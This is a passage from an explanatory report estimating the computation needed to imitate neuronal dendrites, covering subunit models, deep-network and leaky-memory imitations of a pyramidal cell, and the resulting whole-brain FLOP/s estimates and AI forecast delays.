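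Voltage-dependent channels can do the opposite and let neighbouring inputs reinforce one another. The main example is the NMDA receptor, which responds to glutamate, the chemical that most excitatory synapses release. At rest, a magnesium ion blocks the receptor's channel, so glutamate has little effect through it. If nearby inputs raise the voltage, the magnesium leaves, more current enters and the voltage rises further. When enough synapses on one stretch of branch are active together, this feedback sustains itself and produces an NMDA spike. Sodium and calcium channels produce other local spikes. The figures below are approximate and vary with the cell and the branch.

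| Local event | What sets it off | Rough threshold | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium spike | A fast rise in the branch's voltage | about −50 mV | one to a few milliseconds |
| NMDA spike | Glutamate at roughly 10 to 50 neighbouring synapses, plus a raised voltage | about −50 to −40 mV | 50 to several hundred milliseconds |
| Calcium spike | Strong, lasting input, mainly far out on the largest dendrite | about −40 to −30 mV | 20 to 100 milliseconds |

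Neuroscientists often call the longer events plateaus. Most of these spikes stay local. An NMDA spike of 40 or 50 millivolts in a thin branch may raise the voltage at the cell body by only a few millivolts, so the cell usually needs several of them, or additional input, to fire.

When the cell body fires, its spike also travels back out into the dendrites. Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, have one long "apical" dendrite that ends in a tuft of fine branches. If a returning spike coincides with strong input to the tuft, it can trigger a calcium spike, and the cell then fires a burst of spikes.

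A neuron has far fewer branches that can act separately than it has synapses. In simulations from *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a human cell from the cortex's upper layers could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, and a rat cell 14. The human cell had 10,000 to 30,000 synapses in the same calculations.

### The subunit model

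If each branch processes its own inputs before the cell body combines the results, a short formula can describe the cell. Let xₖᵢ be the activity of input i on branch k, and wₖᵢ its synaptic weight.

- point neuron: output = g(Σₖ Σᵢ wₖᵢ xₖᵢ)
- subunit model: output = g(Σₖ aₖ × s(Σᵢ wₖᵢ xₖᵢ))

The function g turns the total at the cell body into firing. In the subunit model, s is the nonlinear function that each branch applies to its own sum, and aₖ is how strongly branch k affects the cell body. If s were a straight line, the two models would be the same.

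Suppose instead that s squares its input. Four active inputs of weight 1 then produce 16 if they share a branch, but 4 if they are on four different branches. *Context association in pyramidal neurons through local synaptic plasticity in apical dendrites* uses a branch sum and nonlinearity of this form, and clustered inputs also excite the cell more than scattered ones there.

The same formula describes a small artificial network with two layers, the branches and the cell body. Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel tested it in *Pyramidal Neuron as Two-Layer Neural Network* (2003). In a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, they activated dozens of synapses at a time in highly varied spatial patterns and tried to predict how fast the cell would fire. A two-layer model, with a subunit for each of the cell's several dozen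 thin branches, explained 94% of the variance, compared with 82% for a one-layer model that ignores the branches.

Including the branches removed two-thirds of the remaining error, but a model without them was already fairly good. Both percentages measure agreement with another model's firing rate rather than the timing of its spikes.

Carlsmith lists two later results that also favour small models. Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) simulated a cortical cell receiving inputs like those in a living brain, and predicted its voltage with over 90% accuracy using a single nonlinearity for the whole dendritic tree. Naud and colleagues (2014) worked with real cortical cells in a dish. Their two-compartment model's score for predicting spike times was 72% of the maximum that the cells' own variability allowed. However, they injected current directly into the cells, which does not activate NMDA receptors,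 so their experiment did not test the nonlinearity that modellers find hardest to capture.

### The tree-structure argument

Even if the subunit model is right, it might require little more computation than a point neuron. Carlsmith credits Dario Amodei with a general argument for this, which is that many kinds of dendritic computation amount to applying a nonlinear function to the sum of some of a neuron's inputs, and a branching tree has room for only a limited number of these functions.

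The models below represent a neuron with 1,000 inputs. We assume that each addition takes 1 FLOP and each nonlinearity takes 10. The second model divides the inputs among ten branches of 100.

- point neuron: 1,000 for the additions + 10 for the final nonlinearity = 1,010 FLOP
- ten subunits: 1,000 for the additions within branches + 100 for ten branch nonlinearities + 10 to add the results at the cell body + 10 for the final nonlinearity = 1,120 FLOP

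Each subunit adds 11 FLOP, so ten of them raise the cost by 11%.

The shape of the dendritic tree limits how many subunits are useful. Signals merge as they flow towards the cell body, and each merger turns two streams into one, so 1,000 inputs can merge at most 999 times. Two nonlinearities in a row on the same stream count as one, because a single function can replace both. A tree therefore doesn't need many more subunits than it has inputs. With 1,000 subunits, the extra computation is 11,000 FLOP, about 11 times that of the point neuron.

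In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explains that if any synapse in a cell could interact directly with any other, the computation required could grow with the square of the number of synapses. For 1,000 inputs, that means a million possible pairs. He finds the tree argument plausible, because activity in one part of a tree cannot quickly influence a distant part, but he would like to see someone state it more precisely. He also notes that it may conflict with the finding that imitating one simulated neuron took a seven-layer network.

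The factor of 11 depends on how many FLOP a nonlinearity takes. Artificial networks commonly use a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, this takes less than 1 FLOP. At 1 FLOP per nonlinearity, dendrites could add at most twice the compute of the point neuron. At 100 FLOP, they could add at most about 90 times the point neuron's compute. The shape of the tree limits how many functions there are, but not how complicated each one is.

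Chris Eliasmith, who built a simulation of 6.5 million neurons that performs simple perception and movement tasks, expects dendritic nonlinearities to increase a neuron's computation only a little. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019*, he guesses that they might double it. He also mentions that some active channels may make the cell simpler by boosting distant inputs that would otherwise fade, so that the total at the cell body is closer to a plain sum.

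### The problem of time steps

Amodei's example compares the two models at a single moment, when both process all 1,000 inputs. But the baseline estimate counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. If each synapse receives one spike a second, 1,000 synapses together receive about one spike per millisecond, so the point neuron's synapses require 1 FLOP per millisecond, not 1,000.

Recomputing 100 branch nonlinearities every millisecond, at only 1 FLOP each, increases the compute required about 100 times, and recomputing 1,000 increases it about 1,000 times. Carlsmith points this out himself, and it is the most serious weakness in using the tree-structure argument to defend his range.

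These factors are larger than the multipliers on the central value of 10^15 FLOP/s because they apply to the lowest version of the synaptic budget. That version assumes 10^11 neurons with a thousand synapses each, one spike a second and 1 FLOP per spike at each synapse, which comes to 10^14 FLOP/s. A hundredfold increase gives 10^16 and a thousandfold increase gives 10^17, or 10 and 100 times the central value. If each nonlinearity takes 10 FLOP, as in Amodei's example, the multipliers are 100 and 1,000.

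A neuron probably has fewer subunits than that. The simulated human cell had 25 independent branches. If every neuron had that many, updating each branch every millisecond at 10 FLOP per update would take 2.5×10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain, a multiplier of about 25. Even this estimate is high, because it assumes that every neuron has as many branches as a large pyramidal cell. About four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and nearly all of those are tiny granule cells with about four short dendrites each.

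A program that computes a neuron's spikes in batches may not need to update the branches every millisecond either. Christiano points out that a batch can safely last as long as the neuron's output takes to travel through other cells and return as input. A signal takes only a millisecond or a few to travel between neighbouring cells in the cortex, so batches would have to be short where the loops are short.

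Updating a branch only when a spike reaches one of its synapses could reduce the computation further. Each synaptic event would then take 1 FLOP for the synapse and about 11 for its branch, which restores a ceiling of roughly the original size however short the time step is. This works if a formula can give the branch's voltage between inputs, as it can for a passive branch. It may not work during an NMDA spike, because the spike can outlast the input that caused it by a hundred milliseconds and its course depends on what other inputs arrive.

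Dendritic spikes are rare on the scale of milliseconds. The simulated hippocampal cell in *Correlations reveal the hierarchical organization of biological networks with latent variables* has 60 end branches and a dendritic spike rate of about 28 per second, which is within the range recorded in the cortex of freely moving rats. If each branch spikes at that rate, the cell produces about 1,700 dendritic spikes a second. Updating every branch each millisecond takes 60,000 calculations a second, most of them for branches that are not spiking at that moment.

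Carlsmith thinks savings of this kind may be possible but does not rely on them. Rahul Sarpeshkar went further and counted the computation for a neuron's firing decision only when the neuron fires. Carlsmith doubts this is enough, since a program cannot determine in advance which inputs will make the neuron fire.

### Doubts about the subunits themselves

The neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann thinks the evidence is weak that a neuron can be modeled as a few subunits that need little compute. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Shaul Druckmann, September 5, 2019*, he calls small multilayer models a guess about how neurons respond to realistic inputs. A detailed neuron model contains so many nonlinear equations that, for some patterns of input, only a giant network could reproduce its output. Nobody knows how often a neuron in a living brain receives such patterns.

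The choice of test inputs therefore matters a great deal. Many dendritic nonlinearities respond most strongly when inputs arrive close together in time and place, and Druckmann says there is evidence that this clustering happens in living brains. Randomly scattered inputs would make a neuron look simpler than it is. In one modelling competition, for example, the organisers assumed that inputs were random and that dendrites just added them up. They injected the resulting current into the cell body, which left out the dendritic processing that complex models are meant to capture. Poirazi and her colleagues varied the placement of their inputs widely, so this criticism applies less to their work.

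They did test their formula against a simulation, and Druckmann doubts that the standard detailed models are adequate. His worst example is calcium, which moves around inside real neurons and affects other channels, while most models treat it as little more than a concentration that rises and falls with the current. He says that nobody knows how many network layers are needed to imitate a neuron, and that ten would be manageable but 500 would be a pain.

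Feedback within the tree is a more specific difficulty. In the subunit formula, signals travel only from branch to cell body, but current in a dendrite flows in both directions, and spikes from the cell body travel back out. *Tuft dendrites of pyramidal neurons operate as feedback-modulated functional subunits* (Eberhardt, Herz and Häusler, 2019) tested the two-layer formula against a detailed model of a hippocampal pyramidal cell. The formula failed for the tuft at the end of the apical dendrite, even when the inputs were too weak to make the cell fire. Adding a signal from the output back to the input of each subunit made the formula work for most of the tuft's branches.

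Including returning spikes in the model adds little arithmetic, perhaps one more addition per subunit per update. This makes it harder to take shortcuts by processing inputs in batches, though. A returning spike reaches the nearer branches within about a millisecond and changes how they respond to the next input, so the program still has to work through the events within each batch in order.

### Whether a program needs the branches

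All of these figures are for the computation needed to imitate a neuron, and performing the neuron's task could take less. Druckmann himself would be extremely surprised if working models of human intelligence contained large amounts of biophysical detail. He expects them to be giant networks of simple artificial neurons, because a model can produce the same kinds of nonlinearity more efficiently by other means. He disagrees with Amodei much more about what is known than about what an AI will need.

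Enough simple units together can perform the same computation as a dendritic branch. Eliasmith found that his models of attention needed more neurons than seemed biologically realistic, and that dendritic nonlinearities would have greatly reduced the number. Moving a nonlinearity from a branch to a separate unit need not change the total amount of arithmetic much. According to the podcast Brain Inspired, which interviewed her, Poirazi now considers efficiency a more important function of dendrites than the extra network layers they provide.

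Safaai and colleagues trained networks of branched artificial neurons to classify images, to test what branches contribute. When connections were limited, spreading them over several compartments improved accuracy in small populations of neurons, but the benefit shrank as populations grew. At 64 neurons with plentiful connections, a tree with one layer of branches was only slightly better than a point neuron under one rule for combining inputs, and not clearly better under the other. With the same resources, deeper trees did no better on clean images, although those with shunting handled noise better. The models left out spikes and NMDA receptors, and classifying small images is a narrow task. Still, the results don't suggest that branches can do anything a somewhat larger network of point neurons cannot.

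Dendrites may matter more for learning. The standard training method for artificial networks sends error signals backwards through the connections, which real synapses do not seem able to do. In *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026) argue that separate compartments solve this problem by letting a neuron hold its activity and an error signal at the same time. They also point out that a neuron's equivalence to a deep network does not show that dendrites are necessary. It could even suggest that they are unnecessary, since point neurons can already form deep networks. If they are right about learning, a computer would gain little from imitating dendrites, because it can calculate the errors directly.

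### Two much higher counts

Ray Kurzweil estimated that matching the brain's abilities would take 10^16 calculations per second. In 2005 he also estimated that simulating its neurons in more detail would take 10^19. He got the higher figure by multiplying about 10^16 synaptic events per second by 10^3 calculations per event, to cover the nonlinearities in dendrites and other parts of the cell.

This total depends as much on the assumed number of synaptic events as on the dendrites. Kurzweil assumed 10^14 connections, at the low end of the usual range, but had each one active 200 times a second. The brain's energy budget allows neurons to average at most about one spike a second. With the baseline's 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second, his 10^3 calculations per event give 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP/s. He based the 10^3 on simulations of neurons, so it reflects the computation needed to simulate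 them.

In 2015, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated that the brain performs about 10^21 FLOP/s. He compared a neuron to a whole convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, and he likened dendritic spikes to the step in which such a network keeps only the strongest responses. He considered his figure a lower bound because it left out the chemistry inside the cell.

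Dettmers's estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s is about 10^10 FLOP/s for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Dettmers also assumed an average firing rate of about 200 spikes a second. For a neuron with 10,000 synapses, these figures give roughly 6,000 FLOP per synaptic event, six times Kurzweil's figure. If the total scales with the firing rate, a rate of 0.1 to 1 spike a second reduces it to between 5×10^17 and 5×10^18 FLOP/s.

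His synapse counts are also doubtful. He placed almost all of the brain's computation in the cerebellum and gave its neurons an average of 25,000 synapses, which is far too many for granule cells with about four dendrites each. That average also conflicts with his own total of 10 trillion synapses for the brain, or about 120 per neuron. A dendrite may resemble a convolutional network, but the resemblance does not establish how large a network would be needed.

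### The multiplier on each view

The last column gives the forecast delay if effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year. The estimate assumes that dendrites add arithmetic but nothing that has to be learned, which is true if every branch applies the same function.

| View | Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Multiplier | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dendrites double the cost (Eliasmith) | 2×10^15 | 2 | 4 months |
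| Tree-structure ceiling, with updates only when spikes arrive | 10^16 | about 11 | 1 year |
| 25 branches, updated every millisecond at 10 FLOP | 2.5×10^16 | 25 | 1.4 years |
| 100 to 1,000 nonlinearities every millisecond at 1 FLOP | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10 to 100 | 1 to 2 years |
| The same at 10 FLOP | 10^17 to 10^18 | 100 to 1,000 | 2 to 3 years |
| Kurzweil, with the baseline's synaptic events | 10^16 to 10^18 | 10 to 1,000 | 1 to 3 years |
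| Kurzweil, as published | 10^19 | 10^4 | 4 years |
| Dettmers, at 0.1 to 1 spike a second | 5×10^17 to 5×10^18 | 500 to 5,000 | 2.7 to 3.7 years |
| Dettmers, as published | 10^21 | 10^6 | 6 years |

Multipliers between 2 and 25 have the best support, because they are based on plausible firing rates and about the number of branches found in detailed simulations. They also depend on the assumption that 10 FLOP is enough to describe a branch. If each of the 25 branches needed its own Hodgkin–Huxley model, at 1.2 million FLOP/s, the total would be 3×10^18 FLOP/s and the multiplier would be 3,000. The table has no row for Druckmann's position, because he thinks nobody yet knows how complicated a branch's response to realistic input is.

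## How large a network is needed to imitate one neuron

Estimates based on subunits assume that each branch of a dendrite does something simple. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) avoided that assumption by training artificial networks of various sizes to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron. The one that succeeded had seven layers. If every neuron in the brain needed such a network, the estimate for the brain would rise to about 2×10^21 FLOP/s, two million times the baseline's central value. A later model imitated the same simulation just as accurately with thousands of times less arithmetic.

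### The simulated cell

The cell is a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's somatosensory cortex, the region that processes touch. The simulation, which Etay Hay and colleagues published in 2011, divides the cell into small compartments and gives each dendritic compartment 12 kinds of ion channel. Beniaguev and colleagues spread excitatory and inhibitory synapses evenly over the whole dendritic tree and gave the excitatory ones NMDA receptors. *Scalable Dendritic Modeling Advances Expressive and Robust Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2024), which reuses their data, lists 639 input sites, 377 on the apical dendrite and 262 on the other dendrites. Each site has one excitatory and one inhibitory input, for a total of 1,278.

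The inputs were random spikes whose rates varied over periods of 10 milliseconds to a second. At its highest rate, the input was equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses each receiving one spike a second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses each receiving four. The cell fired about once a second. For every millisecond, the network had to predict from the recent input whether the cell would fire and what the voltage at its cell body would be.

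Beniaguev and colleagues scored the spike predictions by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The seven-layer network, with 128 units in each layer, reached 0.9911. The cell fires about once a second, so on average about nine of the roughly 999 silent milliseconds in each second score higher than the one with the spike. Many of these probably fall just before or after the spike, because a spike predicted one millisecond late counts as an error. The network also explained 94.6% of the variance in the voltage.

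For comparison, they trained networks on a simple point neuron with 100 synapses. One hidden unit (a unit between a network's inputs and its output) was enough to reach 0.9971. For the pyramidal cell, they tried many networks without the convolutional design, both deep and wide, and none fit well. The version of the study published in *Neuron* in 2021 puts the required depth at five to eight layers.

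### What happens without NMDA receptors

Removing the NMDA receptors, with everything else in the dendrites left in place, made the cell much easier to imitate. A network with a single hidden layer of 128 units then reached 0.9913. The cell needed more input to keep firing once a second, so the two tests were not identical, but NMDA receptors were clearly the main reason for the extra layers.

The one-layer network gave almost no weight to synapses on the apical tuft, so in this simulation the most distant inputs barely affect firing unless NMDA receptors amplify them. Even without those receptors, the cell was more complex than a point neuron, because a network with one hidden unit did not fit it well.

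A separate test used one branch of a smaller pyramidal cell, with nine synapses that had NMDA receptors. A network with four hidden units was enough to imitate the branch's effect on the cell body, including how that effect changed with the order of the inputs. This suggests that a single branch is fairly simple and that most of the difficulty comes from interactions among many branches.

### Converting the network to FLOP/s

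Carlsmith counted the network's multiply-adds, in which a computer multiplies an input by a weight and adds the result to a running total. He assumed that the units in every layer look back over 35 milliseconds. For each millisecond of simulated time, the count is:

- first layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 milliseconds × 128 units = 5.7 million
- other six layers: 6 × 128 inputs × 35 milliseconds × 128 units = 3.4 million

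The network performs about 10^7 multiply-adds per millisecond, or 10^10 per second. Each one takes two FLOP, so imitating one neuron takes about 2×10^10 FLOP/s. Beniaguev told Carlsmith that this figure looked about right. Multiplying it by 10^11 neurons gives 2×10^21 FLOP/s for the brain.

The last multiplication treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell, although most of the brain's neurons are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum. If three-quarters of the cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons are pyramidal cells, there are about 1.2×10^10 of them, and counting only these lowers the total to 2.4×10^20 FLOP/s. The cerebellum also has about 15 million Purkinje cells, whose dendritic trees are even larger. Even if each one needed a hundred times as much computation as a pyramidal cell, they would add only about an eighth to the total.

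Counting only pyramidal cells lowers the estimate by a factor of eight, which still leaves a multiplier of 240,000. Much larger savings come from the way the network processes its inputs.

More than 60% of the network's multiply-adds are in the first layer, and nearly all of those multiply a weight by zero, because most synapses receive no spike in a given millisecond. The input contains at most about 16 spikes per millisecond. A program that processed only the spikes would need 4,480 additions for each one (128 units × 35 milliseconds), so the first layer would take at most about 72,000 additions per millisecond instead of 5.7 million multiply-adds.

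The number of layers is a poor guide to the amount of arithmetic for the same reason. If the one-layer network that imitated the cell without NMDA receptors also used the previous 35 milliseconds of input, it would need 5.7 million multiply-adds per millisecond, well over half as many as the seven-layer network.

### A model with memory

A convolutional network keeps no record of earlier moments, so it has to process the last 35 milliseconds of input again at every step. A neuron carries its past forward in its voltage and chemical concentrations. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) introduces a model that also carries its past forward, using about 20 memory units, which are numbers that fade at different rates. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer of 40 units uses the incoming spikes and the current memory values to update the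 memory. Weighted sums of the memory values then give the predicted voltage and the chance of a spike.

A second version of the model first adds up the signals from neighbouring synapses along 45 artificial branches, so the small network has 45 inputs instead of 1,278. The table compares models trained on the data from Beniaguev and colleagues.

| Model | Adjustable parameters | AUC | Typical voltage error |
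|---|---|---|---|
| Point neuron (leaky integrate-and-fire) | 1,280 | 0.912 | 2.29 mV |
| One memory unit, inputs simply added | 1,286 | 0.926 | 1.60 mV |
| Leaky memory model with branches, small | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 0.66 mV |
| Leaky memory model with branches | 8,104 | above 0.991 | lower than the seven-layer network's |
| Leaky memory model | 53,000 | about 0.991 | lower than the seven-layer network's |
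| LSTM, a general-purpose network with memory | 266,000 | about 0.991 | – |
| Seven-layer convolutional network | about 10 million | 0.9911 | 0.71 mV |

The point neuron does badly, with an AUC of 0.912. At that level, about 88 silent milliseconds in every second score higher than the spike, compared with about nine for the better models. Spieler and colleagues found that an accurate fit took 10 to 20 memory units, and that removing the hidden layer made the fit much worse. Within a branch, though, adding the inputs was enough, and applying a nonlinear function to each branch made the predictions slightly worse. The nonlinear step comes later than in the subunit model, when the hidden units combine the branches with the memory values.

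The model uses each parameter in about one multiply-add per millisecond. The 53,000-parameter version therefore needs about 10^8 FLOP/s, and the 8,104-parameter version needs about 2×10^7 FLOP/s, including a small allowance for updating the memory units.

A program could reduce the arithmetic further without changing the model's output. About 51,000 of the 53,000 parameters connect the inputs to the hidden units. Each input spike leaves a trace that fades over about five milliseconds, and each hidden unit sums these traces before applying its nonlinearity. Since all the traces fade at the same rate, the program can store one fading total for each hidden unit and add to it only when a spike arrives. Each spike then takes 40 additions. At 16 spikes per millisecond, that is 640 FLOP per millisecond, and the rest of the model takes about 3,600. The total is roughly 4×10^6 FLOP/s, 5,000 times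 less than for the seven-layer network.

The fitted model needs about three times the 1.2 million FLOP/s of the Hodgkin–Huxley model. The high end of the baseline estimate allows for a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron, so it nearly covers this imitation of a large pyramidal cell, dendrites included. But the fitted model needs about 16 times as much arithmetic as updating 25 branches every millisecond at 10 FLOP each, so 10 FLOP per branch is probably too low for predictions this accurate.

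The model was easier to shrink because its designers used what they knew about the cell. The version with branches works only if inputs that are neighbours in the data are also neighbours on the tree, and its accuracy drops if they are shuffled. This does not matter much for a brain estimate, which is about how much computation is enough once the right software exists.

### Even simpler descriptions

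Two other studies suggest that much less computation might be enough. In *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018) fitted models of increasing complexity to a simulated pyramidal cell from layer 2/3, near the surface of the cortex. Even a single nonlinear function for the whole dendritic tree predicted the voltage at the cell body with over 90% accuracy.

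Such a model needs one or two additions per spike, plus a few steps every millisecond to update the totals and apply the function. Allowing 50 FLOP per millisecond gives 5×10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, well within the baseline.

This result does not carry over directly to the layer 5 cell. The closest model in the table above, with one memory unit and simple addition, has a typical voltage error of 1.60 mV. That corresponds to explaining about 73% of the variance, judging by the seven-layer network, whose error of 0.71 mV leaves 5.4% unexplained. The two studies used different cells and input patterns, and Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted only the voltage below the firing threshold, whereas Beniaguev and colleagues also predicted spikes. How simple a neuron looks therefore depends a lot on the neuron, its input and what the model has to predict.

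Carlsmith cites the other study, by Li and colleagues (2019), as a sign that a point neuron might be enough. They derived an "effective point neuron" that has a single voltage, plus an extra current to represent interactions between inputs on different parts of the dendritic tree. Their model reproduced the voltage at the cell body of a neuron with complex dendrites.

A model with the form of a point neuron can still take a lot of computation, depending on how many interactions between inputs it has to follow. Suppose it follows every pair of inputs active within the same five milliseconds. At 16 spikes per millisecond, about 80 inputs are active in that window, forming 3,160 pairs. If each pair takes 3 FLOP every millisecond, the model needs about 10^7 FLOP/s, which is more than the leaky memory model needs. Grouping the inputs into 25 branches leaves 300 pairs of branches and reduces the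 total to about 10^6 FLOP/s.

### Human and rat neurons

All the figures for the layer 5 cell come from a rat, and human neurons might be harder to imitate. In July 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a comparison by the same research group. An earlier version of the study, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, describes the method. They simulated 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells, three from each of four depths in the cortex, and trained a convolutional network with three layers of 128 units to imitate each one. Because the network always had the same size, a worse fit indicated a more complex cell. They turned the fit into an index:

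complexity index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) ÷ 2

An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives 1. The mean index was 0.380 for the human cells and 0.224 for the rat cells, a difference about five times the typical spread within a species. The model card for the trained networks, Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, lists all 24 values. The highest rat value is 0.251, below the lowest human value of 0.315.

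Converted back, the index means that for a typical human cell, the network gives about 5.8 silent milliseconds in each second a higher score than the spike. For a typical rat cell, the figure is about 2.8, so the network makes roughly twice as many such errors on human cells. A 2025 review by the group, *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, compares one human cell with one rat cell and reports that the human cell was harder to imitate at every network depth.

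Aizenbud and colleagues found that, of 58 measurements of a cell's shape, the total surface area of its dendrites best predicted the index, explaining 74% of its variation. They also gave every cell rat synapses, which made the gap between human and rat cells much smaller, though the human average was still higher. In these simulations, human NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage and human synapses let through more current. Together these features raised the index a lot, but either alone raised it only slightly. The researchers acknowledge that other laboratories disagree about how different human NMDA receptors are.

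This probably changes the brain estimate little. Every network on the Hugging Face page has an AUC above 0.992, including those for human cells. By the standard that led Beniaguev and colleagues to seven layers, three layers are enough for every human cell in the sample. The comparison is loose because the newer simulations leave out the active ion channels in the dendrites, which were part of what made the original cell difficult to imitate.

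The three-layer networks also have more parameters than the seven-layer one. Each one's file is 59 megabytes, which at four bytes per weight is about 15 million weights. By Carlsmith's method, that is 3×10^10 FLOP/s per cell, slightly more than his original figure. Nobody seems to have fitted a leaky memory model to the human cells yet, and we cannot tell from the index how much larger such a model would have to be.

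### How accurate the imitation has to be

Forecasters need to know how accurately a working AI system would have to imitate neurons, and neuroscientists do not know this. If the brain uses only firing rates, a model does not have to predict spikes to the millisecond. Carlsmith guesses that rates are enough in many parts of the brain but not all. Some sensory systems, for example, clearly depend on precise timing.

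A network's errors can be judged against the variability of real neurons. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) makes this comparison for networks that imitate simulations of human inhibitory neurons. For one cell type, the rate of missed firing was 1.87% between the network and the simulation, 0.59% between the simulation and real cells, 9.23% between one real cell and another, and 20% between repeated trials. The network's errors were much smaller than the cells' own variation, although the experimental figures rest on only one or two recordings per cell.

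If brains work despite variation of that size, a computer imitation probably doesn't need to be much more precise. But Carlsmith points out that apparently random variation in recordings from living animals may be a response to inputs that the experimenters did not measure, and some of it could be useful.

How complex a neuron appears also depends on the level at which researchers observe it. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, a theoretical paper by Dehghani (October 2026), compares this to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. The paper responds to an analysis of mouse recordings in which the separate effects of relatively few other neurons explained more than 90% of the uncertainty about whether a neuron was active. Such a result may not mean that neurons mostly add up their inputs.

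Dehghani shows with a small made-up neuron why this doesn't follow. The neuron has two branches with three inputs each, and every input is either on (1) or off (0). Its chance of firing is:

P = 0.06 + 0.40 × (x₁x₂x₃ + x₄x₅x₆)

A branch has an effect only if all three of its inputs are on, much as an NMDA spike needs several synapses to be active together. A simple model that gives each of the six inputs a separate effect captures 55% of the information they contain about when the neuron fires. If the model is instead given only a summary of each branch, it captures 81% of the information in those summaries. With a single summary at the cell body, it captures 99% of the information in that summary. The neuron is the same in all three cases, but the model looks better with summaries because they omit most of the interactions, along with some of the information about when the neuron fires.

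Success with recordings of whole neurons is therefore weak evidence that the inside of a neuron is simple. But the inside may still take little computation. For example, Dehghani's neuron cannot be reduced to separate effects, but calculating its chance of firing takes only seven arithmetic steps.

### Why a fitted network gives only an upper bound

A network that imitates a neuron shows how much computation is enough, but a smaller network might do just as well. Training adjusts the weights in small steps from a random start, so it can fail to find weights that work even in a network large enough to imitate the neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues called their result an upper bound for this reason. They noted that they had searched only two kinds of network, and released their data so that others could look for smaller models. Three years later, Spieler and colleagues needed only about a thousandth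 as many parameters.

Proving that a certain amount of computation is necessary means proving that no program could manage with less. Such proofs are rare even for simple mathematical functions, and nobody has one for a neuron. The two results on the layer 5 cell show only that certain amounts are sufficient, so they do not conflict, and the lower figure is the better estimate of how much is sufficient.

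But the bound applies only to the simulated cell, with its particular inputs and accuracy target. A real neuron could be harder to imitate. Carlsmith mentions that a better biophysical model, finer detail in space or time, or the changes involved in learning could each raise the figure. The inputs were also random. A small model that is accurate for scattered inputs could fail on clustered ones, which may be common in living brains, and the published figures are not enough to tell whether it would.

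### Hard to predict does not mean powerful

Steigman (2026), in *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, a press release about the comparison of human and rat cells, treats how hard a neuron is to imitate as a measure of its computational power. On this view, a single human neuron has abilities equivalent to a deep network's and could tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs.

The experiments do not show that a neuron does as much useful computation as the network needed to imitate it. As Carlsmith points out, predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but a hurricane cannot do the supercomputer's other jobs. A table of ten million random bits is also very hard to imitate, because an exact copy has to store every bit, but the table does nothing useful. Some of what makes a neuron hard to predict may likewise be a by-product of how biology builds cells, which an AI system could leave out.

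A neuron also has far fewer adjustable parts than the network that imitates it. Training can change all of the seven-layer network's roughly 9 million weights. In Beniaguev and colleagues' account of the neuron, only the input synapses can learn, while the cell's shape and channels fix the deeper layers. A cell with 10,000 synapses would then have about 10,000 adjustable numbers, so it could learn only a small fraction of the functions that the network can. They proposed testing this directly by teaching a neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits, and the TwinProp study later took up the question.

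The fixed layers add arithmetic but almost nothing that an AI system would have to learn, so the shorter forecast delay applies, about a year for each tenfold increase in arithmetic at recent growth rates.

### Estimates for the whole brain

The table gives two totals for each model, one for all 10^11 neurons and one for 1.2×10^10 cortical pyramidal cells. The second is more realistic, because simple models are probably enough for most other neurons. Simulating them with Izhikevich's model would add about 10^15 FLOP/s, which matters only in the last row.

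The leaky memory model deserves the most weight because it matches the accuracy of the seven-layer network on the same data. If it is updated only when spikes arrive, it implies a multiplier of about 50 and a delay of 1.7 years, compared with 240,000 and 5.4 years for the seven-layer network. The single-nonlinearity model would imply almost no delay, but nobody has shown that it can predict the spikes of a cell as complicated as the layer 5 cell.

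| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Brain, all neurons (multiplier) | Brain, pyramidal cells only (multiplier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network (Beniaguev and colleagues) | 2×10^10 | 2×10^21 (2 million) | 2.4×10^20 (240,000) |
| Leaky memory model, 53,000 parameters (Spieler and colleagues) | 10^8 | 10^19 (10,000) | 1.2×10^18 (1,200) |
| Leaky memory model with branches, 8,104 parameters | 2×10^7 | 2×10^18 (2,000) | 2.4×10^17 (240) |
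| Leaky memory model, inputs updated only when spikes arrive | 4×10^6 | 4×10^17 (400) | 5×10^16 (50) |
| Effective point neuron with pairwise interactions (Li and colleagues) | 10^6 to 10^7 | 10^17 to 10^18 (100 to 1,000) | 1.2×10^16 to 1.2×10^17 (12 to 120) |
| One nonlinearity for the whole tree (Ujfalussy and colleagues) | 5×10^4 | 5×10^15 (5) | 6×10^14 (1 to 2, with other neurons included) |

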